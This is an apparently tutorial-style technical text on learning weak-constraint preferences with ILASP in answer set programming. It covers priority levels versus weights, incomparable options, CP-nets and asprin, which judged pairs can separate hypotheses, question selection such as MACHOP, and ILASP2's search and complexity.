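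Whether the distinction between levels and weights matters depends on the options. In the nine-slot interview timetable, the penalty for crowded days is at most 18 points, even when all three days are full. An academic who gives each c1 interview a penalty of 19 points therefore ranks all 512 timetables exactly like one who gives c1 absolute priority. Walking distance has no such limit, so a fixed weight can imitate absolute priority only up to some distance, while levels express it directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports that James Griffin calls this kind of priority "trumping", meaning that any amount of one value outranks any amount of the other. The next section covers whether a set of judged pairs can distinguish levels from weights.

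### Options that cannot be compared

A complete ranking cannot represent two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. Joseph Raz's example in the encyclopedia is a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, which seems wrong.

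Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. Its steps translate into costs as follows:

| Step of the argument | The same step under weak constraints |
|---|---|
| The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one. | The two careers have the same cost at every level. |
| The improved legal career is better than the original legal career. | At the highest level where these two differ, the improved one costs less. |
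| The improved legal career is not better than the musical one. | This is false. The musical career has the same costs as the original legal career, so the improved one beats it too. |
| So the legal and musical careers are not better, worse or equally good. | This does not follow, because the careers tie. |

For example, suppose a bus adds 2,000 penalty points and each metre on foot adds 1, and journeys C and D tie at 4,000 points. If D's walk were 100 metres shorter, its total would fall to 3,900 and it would become the preferred journey. But a traveller who cannot choose between C and D may well be just as undecided after such a small change.

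ILASP's comparison operators do not help. If the user enters the two original careers with `=`, the improved legal career against the original with `<`, and the improved legal career against the musical one with `>=` ("no better than"), no hypothesis reproduces all three judgments. The operator `!=` requires the costs to differ, so one career must be preferred to the other. If the user leaves out the difficult pair, the learned constraints will still rank it.

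A more refined set of weak constraints cannot solve the problem either. If salaries are grouped into broad bands so that a small raise makes no difference, the improved legal career no longer beats the musical one, but it also no longer beats the original legal career. A weak constraint assigns a penalty to each option separately, so it cannot make the raise count in one comparison and not in another.

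Some philosophers reject the argument. Some of them say that one career is better or the two are equally good, but we don't know which. Others say that words such as "better" are vague, and it is indeterminate which of the three relations holds. Neither view adds a relation that a complete ranking would leave out, though the ranking still orders careers that the person cannot. Fossemò and colleagues likewise describe the difficult pairs in their setting as pairs whose order is unknown or uncertain. Chang accepts the argument but thinks that the careers can still be compared. She calls them "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, and weak constraints cannot express it.

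The small-improvement argument has versions about preferences as well as value, so it remains a problem even though ILASP learns what a person prefers rather than what is valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the versions about preferences to the 1950s. The distinction between value and preference does help to some extent on the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, which regards two things as on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either to the other. A person who holds one of these permissible preferences could write it down as weak constraints.

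A tie may be enough for choosing. The economist Amartya Sen held that a choice is justified if no alternative is better than the chosen option, which he called maximisation. Optimisation is stricter. It requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative, so no choice between incomparable options is justified under it. A solver applies Sen's test when it returns every answer set that no other beats. If the legal and musical careers tie, it returns both, and the person may take either, as Sen and Raz would allow if the careers were incomparable.

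A tie and incomparability give different results once the improved legal career is added as an option. If the musical career and the original legal career tie in cost, the improved legal career beats both, so the solver returns only that one. If the musical career is incomparable to both legal careers, it remains a justified choice, and only the original legal career is eliminated. A tie in cost can therefore substitute for incomparability when the user has two options, but it can wrongly eliminate one when there are more.

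Completeness also protects people from ending up with a worse option through a series of choices that each seemed acceptable. Suppose a person chooses music over law and then has the chance to switch to a legal career slightly worse than the original one. If the two are incomparable, switching is justified. Switching again, to a musical career slightly worse than the first, is also justified, and the person ends up with a worse musical career. Someone who follows weak constraints would refuse the first switch, because the musical career ties with the original legal career and is therefore better than the slightly worse one. Defenders of incomparability have answers. John Broome, for instance, argues that whoever chose music over law also rejected every worse legal career, and may switch only by disowning the earlier choice.

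### CP-nets, lexicographic trees and asprin

Other preference languages include CP-nets, which Boutilier and colleagues introduced in 1999 and which let people leave options uncompared. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012) defines a CP-net as a directed graph whose nodes are variables, each with a table of preferences over its values. An arrow means that the preferences over one variable may depend on the value of another. Each preference in a table holds all else being equal.

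Suppose a traveller prefers one bus to two and a shorter walk to a longer one, in each case all else being equal. The CP-net has two nodes and no arrow. Journeys C and D differ in both variables, so neither preference applies to the pair and the net leaves it unranked. If D's walk becomes 100 metres shorter, the new journey is preferred to D but still unranked against C, so all the premises of the small-improvement argument hold. However, a pair may also be unranked only because nobody asked about it. Several complete rankings can be consistent with the same net, and the traveller may hold any one of them.

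A plain CP-net cannot express that buses matter more than walking. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (2011) therefore introduces TCP-nets, which add the relative importance of two variables and allow it to depend on a third. TCP-nets can represent the traveller whose priorities change at night. *CRISNER* (2015), which presents a solver for such languages, also describes CP-theories, in which one variable can matter more than a set of others. But none of these languages can express that one bus counts as much as 500 metres of walking, because their statements contain no numbers. Their statements also apply to a fixed list of variables, whereas one weak constraint on buses applies to journeys with any number of legs.

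Comparisons are also easier for people to check with weak constraints, where they take only some addition, than with a CP-net. In a CP-net, one outcome beats another only if a chain of single changes leads from the worse to the better, with each change an improvement according to some table. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that deciding this is NP-hard even when the graph has no cycles, which means that no fast general method is known. Finding the best outcome of a net without cycles takes only linear time. Graphs with cycles can also contain contradictory preferences, while every set of weak constraints produces some ranking.

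Lexicographic preference trees are closer to priority levels. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) describes a tree with a variable at each node and the most important variable at the root. To compare two outcomes, we start at the root, move down to the first variable on which they differ, and prefer the outcome whose value ranks higher at that node. Both the next variable and the order of its values can depend on the values further up. For example, a tree could place safety above buses on the branch for night and the reverse on the branch for day.

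Weak constraints can reproduce any such tree with a strict order of values at each node. For every node, we penalise each value according to its position in the node's order when the variables above have the values of that branch. The priority level falls by one with each step down the tree. Two outcomes receive equal penalties above the node where they first differ, so the penalties at that node decide which outcome is preferred. The translation may need many constraints, because a tree can have many branches.

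Translation in the other direction often fails. In a tree of this kind, the time of day needs its own node, and the traveller has to prefer day to night or night to day. The weak constraints above use `night` as a condition without ranking it against day, so a bus ride by day ties with one at night. Such trees cannot express exchange rates either. *An extended Knowledge Compilation Map* (2021) uses a broader definition, in which a node may contain several variables and its table may include ties or leave values unranked.

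The asprin system is the most general of these. Brewka, Delgrande and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Preferences in Answer Set Programming*, require only that a preference be reflexive and transitive, so it may leave answer sets unranked. Users state simple preferences and combine them. If `buses` stands for having fewer buses and `walking` for walking a shorter distance, two ways of combining them are:

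```
#preference(all, lexico){ 2 :: **buses ; 1 :: **walking }.
#preference(all, pareto){ **buses ; **walking }.
```

The version with `lexico` gives buses priority, as weak constraints at levels 2 and 1 would. Brewka and colleagues rebuild a solver's ordinary optimisation statements this way, as a `lexico` combination of weighted sums. The version with `pareto` ranks one journey above another only if it is at least as good on both criteria and better on one. This leaves journeys C and D unranked, even after a small improvement to D. Another type, `subset`, prefers one answer set to another if its faults are only some of the other's, so two answer sets that each have a fault the other lacks remain unranked. The library also includes CP-nets, and users can define new types by writing a small program that decides whether one answer set beats another. The program examines both answer sets together,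 so a small raise can count in one comparison and not in another.

This generality makes the search for an optimal answer set harder. asprin uses a solver to find any answer set, then a better one, and so on until no better one exists. In the worst case, the number of steps grows exponentially. For weighted sums, a solver can instead find the best total by binary search, which takes far fewer steps.

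ILASP can learn weak constraints but not `pareto` or `subset` statements. A user who wants to leave some options uncompared could still do so by combining ILASP with asprin. Philosophers often regard a comparison as relative to some consideration, such as income or a sense of purpose when comparing careers. The user could collect judgments on each consideration separately, run ILASP once for each, and join the learned lists of weak constraints in asprin with `pareto`. Each list would rank all the careers on one consideration, and two careers would remain unranked overall if each did better than the other on some consideration.

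## When judged pairs fix the priorities and when they do not

ILASP searches for the shortest hypothesis that reproduces a person's judgments, but other hypotheses often reproduce them too and rank the remaining pairs differently. Before treating a learned list as someone's priorities, a reader has to check which parts follow from the judgments and which come from the mode bias or the preference for short hypotheses.

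### Two judgments about four journeys

In the journey example from ILASP's documentation, walking distance alone was enough to reproduce the two judgments, that a is better than b and that c and d are equal. Two other single constraints would also do:

| Single constraint | a | b | c | d | Reproduces both judgments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metres walked | 500 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Walks through areas rated above 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
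| Sum of the crime ratings of all legs | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Number of buses | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | No, a and b tie |
| Total distance | 3,500 | 5,000 | 3,400 | 4,000 | No, c and d differ |

The sum of crime ratings takes only one condition:

```
:~ leg_crime_rating(L, C). [C@1, L, C]
```

If the mode bias allows the rating as a weight, ILASP will choose this constraint over the one on walking distance, which needs two conditions. The traveller's list would then penalise bus rides through bad areas, although neither judgment was about that.

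A third question, whether the traveller prefers a or c, separates the candidates well. The documentation's three-level list (dangerous walks, then buses, then walking distance) favours a, which has fewer buses. Walking distance alone favours c, and the other two single constraints that fit leave a and c tied. If the traveller chooses a, all three single constraints fail, but a list with buses above walking distance reproduces the three judgments without a constraint on danger. That list fails only if the traveller also prefers c to b, because b has fewer buses.

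Even a complete ranking of the four journeys, with a first, c and d tied, and b last, does not lead to the three-level list. Ranking dangerous walks above buses reproduces all six comparisons without using walking distance. So does a single level with a penalty of 2 for a dangerous walk and 1 for a bus, which gives a, b, c and d totals of 1, 3, 2 and 2. To support a constraint on walking distance, the traveller has to compare two journeys that tie on danger and buses, such as one-bus journeys with safe walks of 400 metres and two kilometres.

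### Strict priority or a trade-off

The rivalry between two levels and one level with different weights matters most to anyone who wants to read the list as priorities. A smaller example isolates it. Suppose journeys differ only in the number of walks through high-crime areas, h, and the number of buses, b, and the background knowledge defines `danger(L)` and `bus(L)` for the legs concerned. The traveller judges that P is better than Q and that Q is better than R. One hypothesis gives danger strict priority:

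```
:~ danger(L). [1@2, L]
:~ bus(L). [1@1, L]
```

The other treats a dangerous walk as being as bad as three buses:

```
:~ danger(L). [3@1, L]
:~ bus(L). [1@1, L]
```

| Journey | h | b | Costs with two levels | Cost with weights 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 0, then 1 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 2 | 0, then 2 | 2 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 1, then 0 | 3 |
| S | 0 | 4 | 0, then 4 | 4 |

Both hypotheses rank P above Q and Q above R, but they disagree about R and S. Under strict priority, four buses are better than one dangerous walk, whereas the weights 3 and 1 make the walk better.

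The weights 3 and 1 are one choice among many. Suppose a dangerous walk adds x penalty points and a bus adds y at the same priority level. P beats Q if y < 2y, so y must be positive. Q beats R if 2y < x, so x must be more than twice y. Any ratio x/y above 2 therefore fits. R beats S if the ratio is below 4, but S beats R if it is above 4, as it does under strict priority.

More judgments can raise the lower limit on the ratio. If the traveller prefers S to R, the ratio must exceed 4, and if the traveller would rather take ten buses than one dangerous walk, it must exceed 10. No finite number of such answers can establish strict priority, because large enough weights give the same ordering as priority levels on any finite set of options. But a single sincere preference for R over S is enough to show a trade-off, in which danger does not have strict priority over buses.

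The hypothesis ILASP returns for P, Q and R therefore depends on the mode bias. Suppose it allows two levels, only the weights 1 and −1, and one constraint for each criterion. On a single level, x would have to exceed 2, which is impossible with these weights. With buses on the higher level, the first judgment requires a positive weight for buses, and then R beats Q because R has no buses. The only hypothesis left is danger above buses, each with weight 1. The traveller never said that danger has strict priority, but the person who set up the task chose a mode bias that made it the only way to reproduce the answers. If the mode bias allowed one level and the weights 1 and 3, ILASP would learn the trade-off from the same two judgments.

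The interview example of Law and colleagues has the same feature. Their mode bias allows the weights 1 and −1 and two levels, and their optimal solution puts avoiding c1 interviews above avoiding crowded days. Under that mode bias, they report, the other optimal solutions are equivalent to it. But suppose the user also allowed the weight 9 and put both constraints on one level, with 9 points for each c1 interview:

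| Ordering | Better timetable | Worse timetable |
|---|---|---|
| First cautious ordering | At most 9 points | At least 11 points |
| Second cautious ordering | At most 4 points | At least 6 points |
| Brave ordering, for one pair | 10 points | 11 points |

This hypothesis satisfies all three orderings and has the same length, but it encodes different priorities. It prefers one c1 interview (9 points) to seven c2 interviews (10 points), whereas the two-level solution prefers the seven. Many academics would agree with the first preference, but none of the three orderings covers this comparison.

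An option in ILASP3, a later version of the algorithm, also has the same effect because it allows only one weak constraint at each priority level. With this option on, ILASP cannot weigh two constraints against each other, whatever weights the mode bias allows. Law reports in his doctoral thesis (2018) that he used it in his experiments on journey preferences with noisy judgments.

### Short hypotheses and the choice of vocabulary

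Preferring short hypotheses does not help choose between levels and weights, because neither counts towards length. The two hypotheses for P, Q, R and S both have length 2, so if the mode bias admits both, both are optimal.

Length does affect which criteria appear in the list. Suppose P takes 20 minutes, Q 30, R 45 and S 50, and the traveller cares only about arriving early. If the mode bias mentions danger and buses but not duration, ILASP still reproduces both judgments with a list that gives danger higher priority than buses. That list ranks S above R, although the traveller prefers R, and the user cannot tell from the output that danger and buses have replaced duration. If the user adds duration to the mode bias, a single constraint on minutes reproduces both judgments with length 1, so ILASP returns that constraint.

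A larger vocabulary does not guarantee that ILASP learns the right criterion either. A different traveller might actually prioritise danger over buses and give the same two answers. With duration in the mode bias, ILASP would return the constraint on minutes for this traveller too. Each extra condition makes it more likely that the right criterion is available, but it also adds competing criteria that only further judgments can exclude.

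A missing condition may leave a task with no solution, which at least shows the user that something is missing, but the user gets no such sign if a substitute fits. Law and colleagues proved that a task meeting certain requirements always has a solution when the hypothesis space is unrestricted. They point out that these requirements no longer suffice once a mode bias limits the space, because the bias may be too restrictive.

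Definitions in the background knowledge also change what ILASP learns from the same judgments, because they shorten some hypotheses and not others. In the journey example, the constraint on dangerous walks needs three literals, counting the comparison `C > 3`, while the one on walking distance needs two, so ILASP would choose the latter. If the user defines `danger(L)` in the background, the constraint on dangerous walks needs only one literal and becomes the shorter of the two.

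These assumptions also let ILASP learn from few judgments. Law's thesis compares a weak constraint with a CP-net, the graph of conditional preferences from the previous section, for a person who wants to minimise a distance with values from 1 to 4. The CP-net has to list the values in order, so it needs at least three examples, plus one for each further value. The weak constraint `:~ distance(D). [D@1]` needs only a few examples, whatever the range of distances.

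The saving depends on longer walks always being better or always being worse. Suppose someone likes 2 km walks best and likes both shorter and longer walks less. From the judgment that 2 km is better than 4 km, ILASP would learn to penalise distance, and so would rank 1 km above 2 km. A CP-net would leave that pair unranked until the person was asked about it.

### Which hypotheses examples can tell apart

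So far the problem has been a shortage of suitable judgments. A separate matter is whether any judgment could separate two given hypotheses. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *The complexity and generality of learning answer set programs*, answer this for several ways of learning answer set programs. A learning framework, meaning a kind of task with its permitted examples, can distinguish H1 from H2 with respect to background knowledge B if some task with that background has H1 as a solution and does not have H2 as one. Their conditions, which Law's thesis also proves, are exact:

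| Permitted examples | Condition for distinguishing H1 from H2 |
|---|---|
| Brave: statements that must hold together in at least one answer set | B ∪ H1 has an answer set that B ∪ H2 lacks |
| Cautious: statements that must hold in every answer set | B ∪ H1 has an answer set, and either B ∪ H2 has none or something holds in every answer set of B ∪ H1 but not in every one of B ∪ H2 |
| Positive and negative examples | B ∪ H1 and B ∪ H2 have different answer sets |
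| The same, plus ordering examples | They have different answer sets or order them differently |
| The same, plus contexts | They are not strongly equivalent, or some context makes them order their answer sets differently |

Weak constraints don't change which answer sets exist, so only the last two rows can distinguish two lists of them. For the journeys, only the last row helps, because the background is empty and, without contexts, the program has a single answer set with nothing to compare it to. With contexts, R and S become two situations that the two-level list and the weighted list order differently, so either answer from the traveller excludes one of the lists.

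A task may accept one hypothesis and reject another even when no task can do the reverse. Law's thesis illustrates this with a coin that can land on heads or tails, an empty hypothesis, and a hypothesis that penalises heads. If the only operator is `<`, the judgment that tails is better than heads accepts the penalty and rejects the empty hypothesis. No task does the reverse, because the empty hypothesis ties the two outcomes. A task that accepts it therefore cannot contain any orderings, and without orderings the penalty is also a solution. Adding the operator `=` makes the reverse possible, since the judgment that heads and tails are equally good accepts the empty hypothesis and rejects the penalty.

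ILASP prefers short hypotheses, so it leaves out a criterion unless some judgment requires it. When a criterion is missing from the list, a reader cannot tell whether the person is indifferent to it or was never asked about it. If the person judges two options that differ only in that criterion to be equal, this shows that they are indifferent to it.

Contexts can also separate hypotheses that ordering examples over the original timetables cannot, such as a penalty on c1 interviews and a penalty on interviews that are not for c2. For example, a context can add a Thursday slot for a third course, c3. If the academic then judges one Thursday interview to be exactly as good as one c2 interview on Monday, only the penalty on c1 interviews fits.

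A target usually has many rivals, and a framework that can exclude each one separately may be unable to exclude them all in one task. Suppose the target hypothesis is that a coin can land either way, and its rivals are that it always lands on heads and that it always lands on tails. A brave task can exclude the first rival by requiring an answer set with tails, or the second by requiring one with heads. It cannot exclude both, because it describes a single answer set and no answer set contains both outcomes. Law and colleagues proved that in every other framework they studied, the user can avoid this problem by merging the examples of two tasks into one task that accepts only their common solutions.

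For preferences, this means that the user can pool the judgments. If each of n rivals orders at least one pair differently from the target, then n judgments, one for each rival, exclude them all. This result covers finite sets of rivals, but strict priority for danger has infinitely many, in which a dangerous walk carries the same penalty as three buses, four buses, five buses and so on. Each of these ratios is excluded by some pair, but no finite set of pairs excludes them all.

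Law and colleagues also define a version with several targets, in which every hypothesis in one set must be a solution of a single task and no hypothesis in another set may be. The judgments on P, Q and R are a small example. The two-level list and the weights 3 and 1 both satisfy them, but equal weights do not, because they give R a penalty of 1 point, so R beats Q.

These theorems concern what some set of examples could achieve when the hypothesis space is unrestricted. They do not determine how many judgments a person will have to make, or which ones.

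### Choosing the next pair

ILASP learns from the pairs it receives, so someone else must choose them. After the first two answers, four pairs among P, Q, R and S are unjudged. The ranking of P and R follows by transitivity. P against S and Q against S compare different numbers of buses, and all hypotheses that fit the answers so far agree on how to rank each pair, at least with these two criteria. Only R against S is worth asking about.

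A user of ILASP can check whether a pair is still open by running the task twice, once with R over S added to the judgments and once with S over R. If both runs return hypotheses of length 2, the earlier answers leave the pair open. If only one run finds a solution, the user can repeat the test with a wider mode bias. The run with R over S fails with only the weights 1 and −1 but succeeds once the weight 3 is available, so the mode bias had ruled out that answer before the traveller gave it.

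When the options have limits, an extreme pair can settle in practice whether strict priority holds. Suppose no journey in the city needs more than six buses, and the user asks whether the traveller would rather take six buses or one dangerous walk. If the answer is six buses, only ratios above 6 still fit, and they all rank the city's journeys exactly as strict priority does. If the answer is the dangerous walk, strict priority is ruled out and the ratio lies between 2 and 6. Questions about three, four or five buses then narrow the range.

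Assuming strict priority from the start makes the questioning much shorter. With five criteria, each a penalty of weight 1 on its own level, there are 5! = 120 possible priority orderings. A choice between two options can at best halve the number of remaining orderings, so the worst case takes at least seven questions. Seven are enough if each question compares an option whose only fault is on one criterion with an option whose only fault is on another. Each answer shows which criterion ranks higher, so finding the ordering is the same as sorting five items, which the best method does in at most seven comparisons. The answers would not show whether the person would trade one criterion for another, because the questions never offer two faults of one kind against one of another.

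Researchers have studied how to choose preference-elicitation questions mostly for models with numerical weights. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a modeller designs a pair of products, the person chooses one, and the modeller uses the answer to design the next pair. Its method tracks the set of weights consistent with all answers so far and picks questions that shrink it. For the traveller, that set begins as every ratio above 2, and the question about R and S cuts it at 4. The method assumes the person has exactly one true utility function and never answers by mistake.

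The same choice arises with readable models. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) learns a decision tree from pairwise comparisons, then selects the two regions whose comparison would be most informative and shows the person a point from each. In its illustration, three points have first coordinates of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the person likes the middle one best and the right one least. The tree places the best region between 0.3 and 0.6, with each boundary halfway between neighbouring points. Any other cuts between the same points would reproduce the three judgments equally well, so the rule looks more exact than the answers it was learned from.

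### The MACHOP method

Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, tested their way of choosing pairs on real people. They study explanations of single puzzle steps. For example, one explanation of why a Sudoku cell must contain 6 uses eight filled cells and one block rule, while another uses four filled cells, two block rules and one row rule. The second is smaller, but the first is easier to follow. They describe each explanation by features such as the number of filled cells or row rules, and they assume that a person prefers the explanation with the lowest weighted sum of these features. In ASP terms, the person's preferences are weak constraints on a single level with unknown weights.

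The starting point is the Choice Perceptron, an existing method. In each round it shows a person the best explanation under the current weights and a second one that is also good but different. The person chooses one or declares indifference. After a choice, the method takes the rejected explanation's value for each feature minus the chosen one's, multiplies the difference by a learning rate, and adds the result to that feature's weight.

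Features on different scales distort this update. Suppose all weights start at 1, the learning rate is 1, and the person picks the first explanation above. The weight for filled cells falls to 1 + (4 − 8) = −3, while the weights for block rules and row rules rise only to 2. Foschini and colleagues therefore divide each feature by its larger value in the pair shown. The filled-cell counts of 8 and 4 become 1 and 0.5, and their weight falls only to 0.5.

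They also found that the second explanation was often no better than the first on any feature, which made the answer obvious. The traveller's first judgment has this flaw. Q has more buses than P and no less danger, so preferring P shows only that buses are unwelcome. MACHOP (Multi-Armed CHOice Perceptron) requires the second explanation to be strictly better on at least one feature, so choosing between the two requires a trade-off, as it does with R and S.

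MACHOP's other change concerns which features should differ. It gives each feature i a score:

u_i = q_i + 2 · √(log |Q| / N_i)

Here |Q| is the number of pairs shown so far, N_i is the number of those pairs in which feature i differed, and q_i is the share of those N_i pairs in which the person picked the option with the lower value. The second explanation should differ from the first mainly on features with high scores. If a feature differed in nine of ten pairs and the person picked the lower value in eight of them, its score is 0.89 + 1.01 = 1.90. If a feature differed in only two pairs and the person picked the lower value in one, its score is 0.50 + 2.15 = 2.65, so the next pair will put more emphasis on it. A feature that has never differed has an infinite score.

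Foschini and colleagues first used simulated users who made mistakes in 10% of their answers. After 100 questions, they measured how far the cost of the learned explanations, calculated with the simulated user's own weights, exceeded that of the best available ones. On Sudoku, the average excess was 2.0 times the best cost with the Choice Perceptron and 0.4 times with MACHOP. On logic-grid puzzles, it was 3.8 times with the Choice Perceptron and 0.9 times with MACHOP.

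Thirty people then answered up to 50 questions for each method on Sudoku. At three points, the researchers let them choose between the explanation their learned weights produced and the smallest available explanation, for each of the 56 steps in a new puzzle:

| Questions answered | MACHOP's explanation chosen | Smallest explanation chosen | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% | 52.2% | 22.6% |
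| 30 | 70.7% | 10.8% | 18.5% |
| 50 | 72.6% | 13.2% | 14.3% |

In the same test, people chose the Choice Perceptron's explanations 44.8% of the time after 30 questions and 38.8% after 50. The researchers suspect that the Choice Perceptron overfitted. MACHOP took one to three seconds on average to generate a question. Each person judged about 400 pairs in a session that lasted 45 to 90 minutes.

After ten answers, the learned weights did worse than a simple rule that ignored the person. After thirty they did much better, and twenty more answers added little. The test measured whether people liked the explanations that the weights selected, and different weights can select the same explanation. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the weights make good recommendations than that they describe what each person cares about. The features were fixed in advance, and the model had no priority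 levels, so it would represent a person's strict priority as one very large weight.

Two of MACHOP's ideas would carry over to ILASP. Each option in a pair should be better than the other on some criterion, and new pairs should vary conditions that earlier pairs did not. The second idea needs more care in ILASP, because a weak constraint can depend on circumstances as well as on features of the options. The traveller who cares more about danger than about buses, but only at night, could judge any number of daytime journeys, and the shortest hypothesis would never include the time. To find the exception, someone has to suspect that the time matters, add it to the mode bias and have the traveller judge the same pair at night.

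## How ILASP searches for weak constraints, and what the search costs

ILASP has to find the shortest hypothesis that the mode bias allows and that reproduces the user's judgments. Testing every hypothesis in turn soon becomes impractical. In the interview experiments of Law and colleagues, the mode bias generates 184 candidate weak constraints, which combine into 1,038,405 hypotheses of at most three constraints. ILASP therefore gives the search to an answer set solver.

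### The task as a second program

ILASP2 translates the learning task into a second answer set program, whose answer sets represent hypotheses. The program has a switch for each candidate rule, and a choice rule lets the solver turn on any of the switches. The rules whose switches are on make up the hypothesis. *Online appendix for the paper Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2015) gives the full translation.

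The second program must also represent the timetables. A judgment concerns two timetables, so the translation gives every statement an extra argument identifying its answer set. For example, `in_as(assign(t,1), 4)` means that answer set 4 has an interview in the first Tuesday slot. The program contains one copy of these statements for each positive example and two for each brave ordering. Hard constraints require every copy to match its description and the first copy of a brave ordering to be preferred to the second.

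Each weak constraint becomes an ordinary rule that records a penalty. The constraint W2, which charges one point for each day in use, becomes:

```
w(1, 1, args(D), X) :- in_as(assign(D,S), X), as(X), in_h(w2).
```

If the switch for W2 is on and answer set X has an interview on day D, the solver records a penalty of 1 at level 1 for that day. A second interview on the same day produces the same record, so the day counts only once.

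Further rules add up the records and compare the totals. Answer set 1 beats answer set 2 if it has the lower total at some level and answer set 2 does not have the lower total at any higher level. This is equivalent to the standard definition, which requires equal totals at all higher levels, because if answer set 1 also has a lower total at a higher level, the highest such level decides the comparison in its favour. Law, Russo and Broda (2015) prove this equivalence in *Proof of the Soundness and Completeness of ILASP2*.

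Negative examples and cautious orderings are harder to encode. They impose a condition on every answer set or every pair, whereas each answer set of the second program shows only one selection of timetables. The translation therefore permits violations but marks them with the statement `violating`. The cost of an answer set that represents hypothesis H is then:

- 2|H| if it contains `violating`
- 2|H| + 1 if it does not

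The solver minimizes cost, so it finds shorter hypotheses first and, among hypotheses of equal length, those with a visible violation first. If the lowest cost is odd, no remaining hypothesis of that length has a violation, because a violation would have lowered the cost by one.

### Violating reasons

ILASP1, the 2014 version, listed all hypotheses of a given length that had violations and excluded them one by one. ILASP2 instead records why a hypothesis fails and excludes every hypothesis that fails for the same reason. Law and colleagues call these records violating reasons. A reason is either a violating interpretation, which is an answer set that matches a negative example, or a violating pair, which is two answer sets that break a cautious ordering. The search runs as follows:

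1. The solver finds the best hypothesis that remains.
2. If its cost is odd, ILASP2 stops and returns all hypotheses with that cost.
3. If its cost is even, ILASP2 reads the violating interpretation or pair from the solver's answer and stores it.
4. ILASP2 adds rules that exclude every hypothesis with this violation, and returns to step 1.

The rules in step 4 apply the test for answer sets from the first section to a stored timetable. After ILASP finds a violating interpretation, every later hypothesis must make the stored timetable fail the test. After it finds a violating pair, every later hypothesis must either make one of the two timetables fail the test or rank the first above the second.

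The small timetable task from the section on ordering examples shows the steps. Its negative example rules out interviews in the busy first Monday slot, and its cautious ordering ranks a Tuesday-only timetable above one that covers both days. Law and colleagues compare three hypotheses for it, H1 to H3. Suppose that the hypothesis space contains only the hard constraint against interviews in busy slots and W2. W2 alone is then a fourth possibility:

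| Hypothesis | Length | Why it fails | Lowest cost in the second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: empty | 0 | Allows the busy slot and ties the two descriptions | 0 |
| W2 alone | 1 | Allows the busy slot | 2 |
| H2: hard constraint | 2 | Ties the two descriptions | 4 |
| H3: hard constraint and W2 | 3 | Does not fail | 7 |

In the first round, the solver returns H1. Suppose it also returns the timetable whose only interview is in the busy slot. ILASP2 stores this timetable, which excludes H1 and W2 alone, because a weak constraint removes no answer sets. In the second round, the solver returns H2 with two tied timetables, one with both Tuesday interviews and one with the second Monday slot and the first Tuesday slot. ILASP2 stores the pair, which excludes H2. The two stored reasons have now excluded three hypotheses. In the third round, the solver returns H3 with a cost of 7, and the search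 ends. The solver could have returned the tied pair first, which would have changed the rounds but not the result.

When the hypothesis space contains only weak constraints, every stored timetable remains an answer set, so a violating pair just has to be ordered correctly by all later hypotheses. This saves ILASP2 a lot of work on cautious orderings. One such ordering in the nine-slot task covers 1,024 pairs of timetables, but ILASP2 adds a pair only when the current hypothesis orders it incorrectly.

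### What the search guarantees

Law and colleagues prove that if ILASP2 terminates, it returns exactly the set of optimal solutions, so it is sound and complete. It always terminates if the background knowledge and the hypothesis space have a finite grounding, meaning that replacing all variables with the values that fit produces a finite program. The number of hypotheses is then finite, and each round excludes at least one. Timetables and journeys with a fixed list of slots or legs meet this condition. A background with the fact `n(0).` and the rule `n(X+1) :- n(X).` does not, since it generates numbers forever.

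With all the optimal solutions, a user can check whether other lists of the same length reproduce the judgments. The corresponding theorem for ILASP3 and ILASP4, in *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming*, guarantees only one optimal solution, or a report that none exists.

### How hard the problem is

The complexity results are for propositional tasks, whose background and hypothesis space contain no variables. Checking whether a hypothesis solves such a task is DP-complete. DP is the class of problems that combine a question whose "yes" answers have short proofs with one whose "no" answers do. A matching answer set or pair of answer sets proves that the hypothesis covers a positive example or a brave ordering, and a counterexample proves that it violates a negative example or a cautious ordering.

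The check can be as hard as any problem in DP, because a standard DP-complete problem reduces to it. That problem is to decide, given two logical formulas, whether the first is satisfiable and the second is not. The background leaves each variable free to be true or false, and derives `f` when the first formula holds and `g` when the second does. With `f` as a positive example and `g` as a negative one, the empty hypothesis solves the task exactly when the answer is yes.

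Law and colleagues prove that deciding whether any solution exists is NP^NP-complete. This means we could solve the problem by guessing a hypothesis and its supporting answer sets, then checking for a counterexample with one call to an NP oracle, a hypothetical procedure that solves any NP problem instantly. ILASP2 has no such oracle, so it alternates between proposing hypotheses and collecting counterexamples. No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Tasks without ordering examples are in the same complexity class, so adding such examples does not make the problem harder by this measure.

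Preference tasks are often easier than the general result suggests. When each option has only one answer set, as in the journey tasks, checking a hypothesis means adding up penalties. Deciding whether a solution exists is then in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. The number of possible hypotheses can still be very large. Variables also add computation, because a weak constraint with four variables that take ten values each can have 10,000 instances.

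### Running times in the 2015 experiments

Law and colleagues first compared ILASP2 with ILASP1 on learning the rules of Sudoku from a hypothesis space of 283 rules:

| Version | What it found before the first solution | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ILASP1 | 332,437 violating hypotheses | 486.2 s |
| ILASP2 | 9 violating reasons | 0.69 s |

ILASP2 was about 700 times faster. The Sudoku task contains no preferences, though, so this result supports violating interpretations and leaves violating pairs untested.

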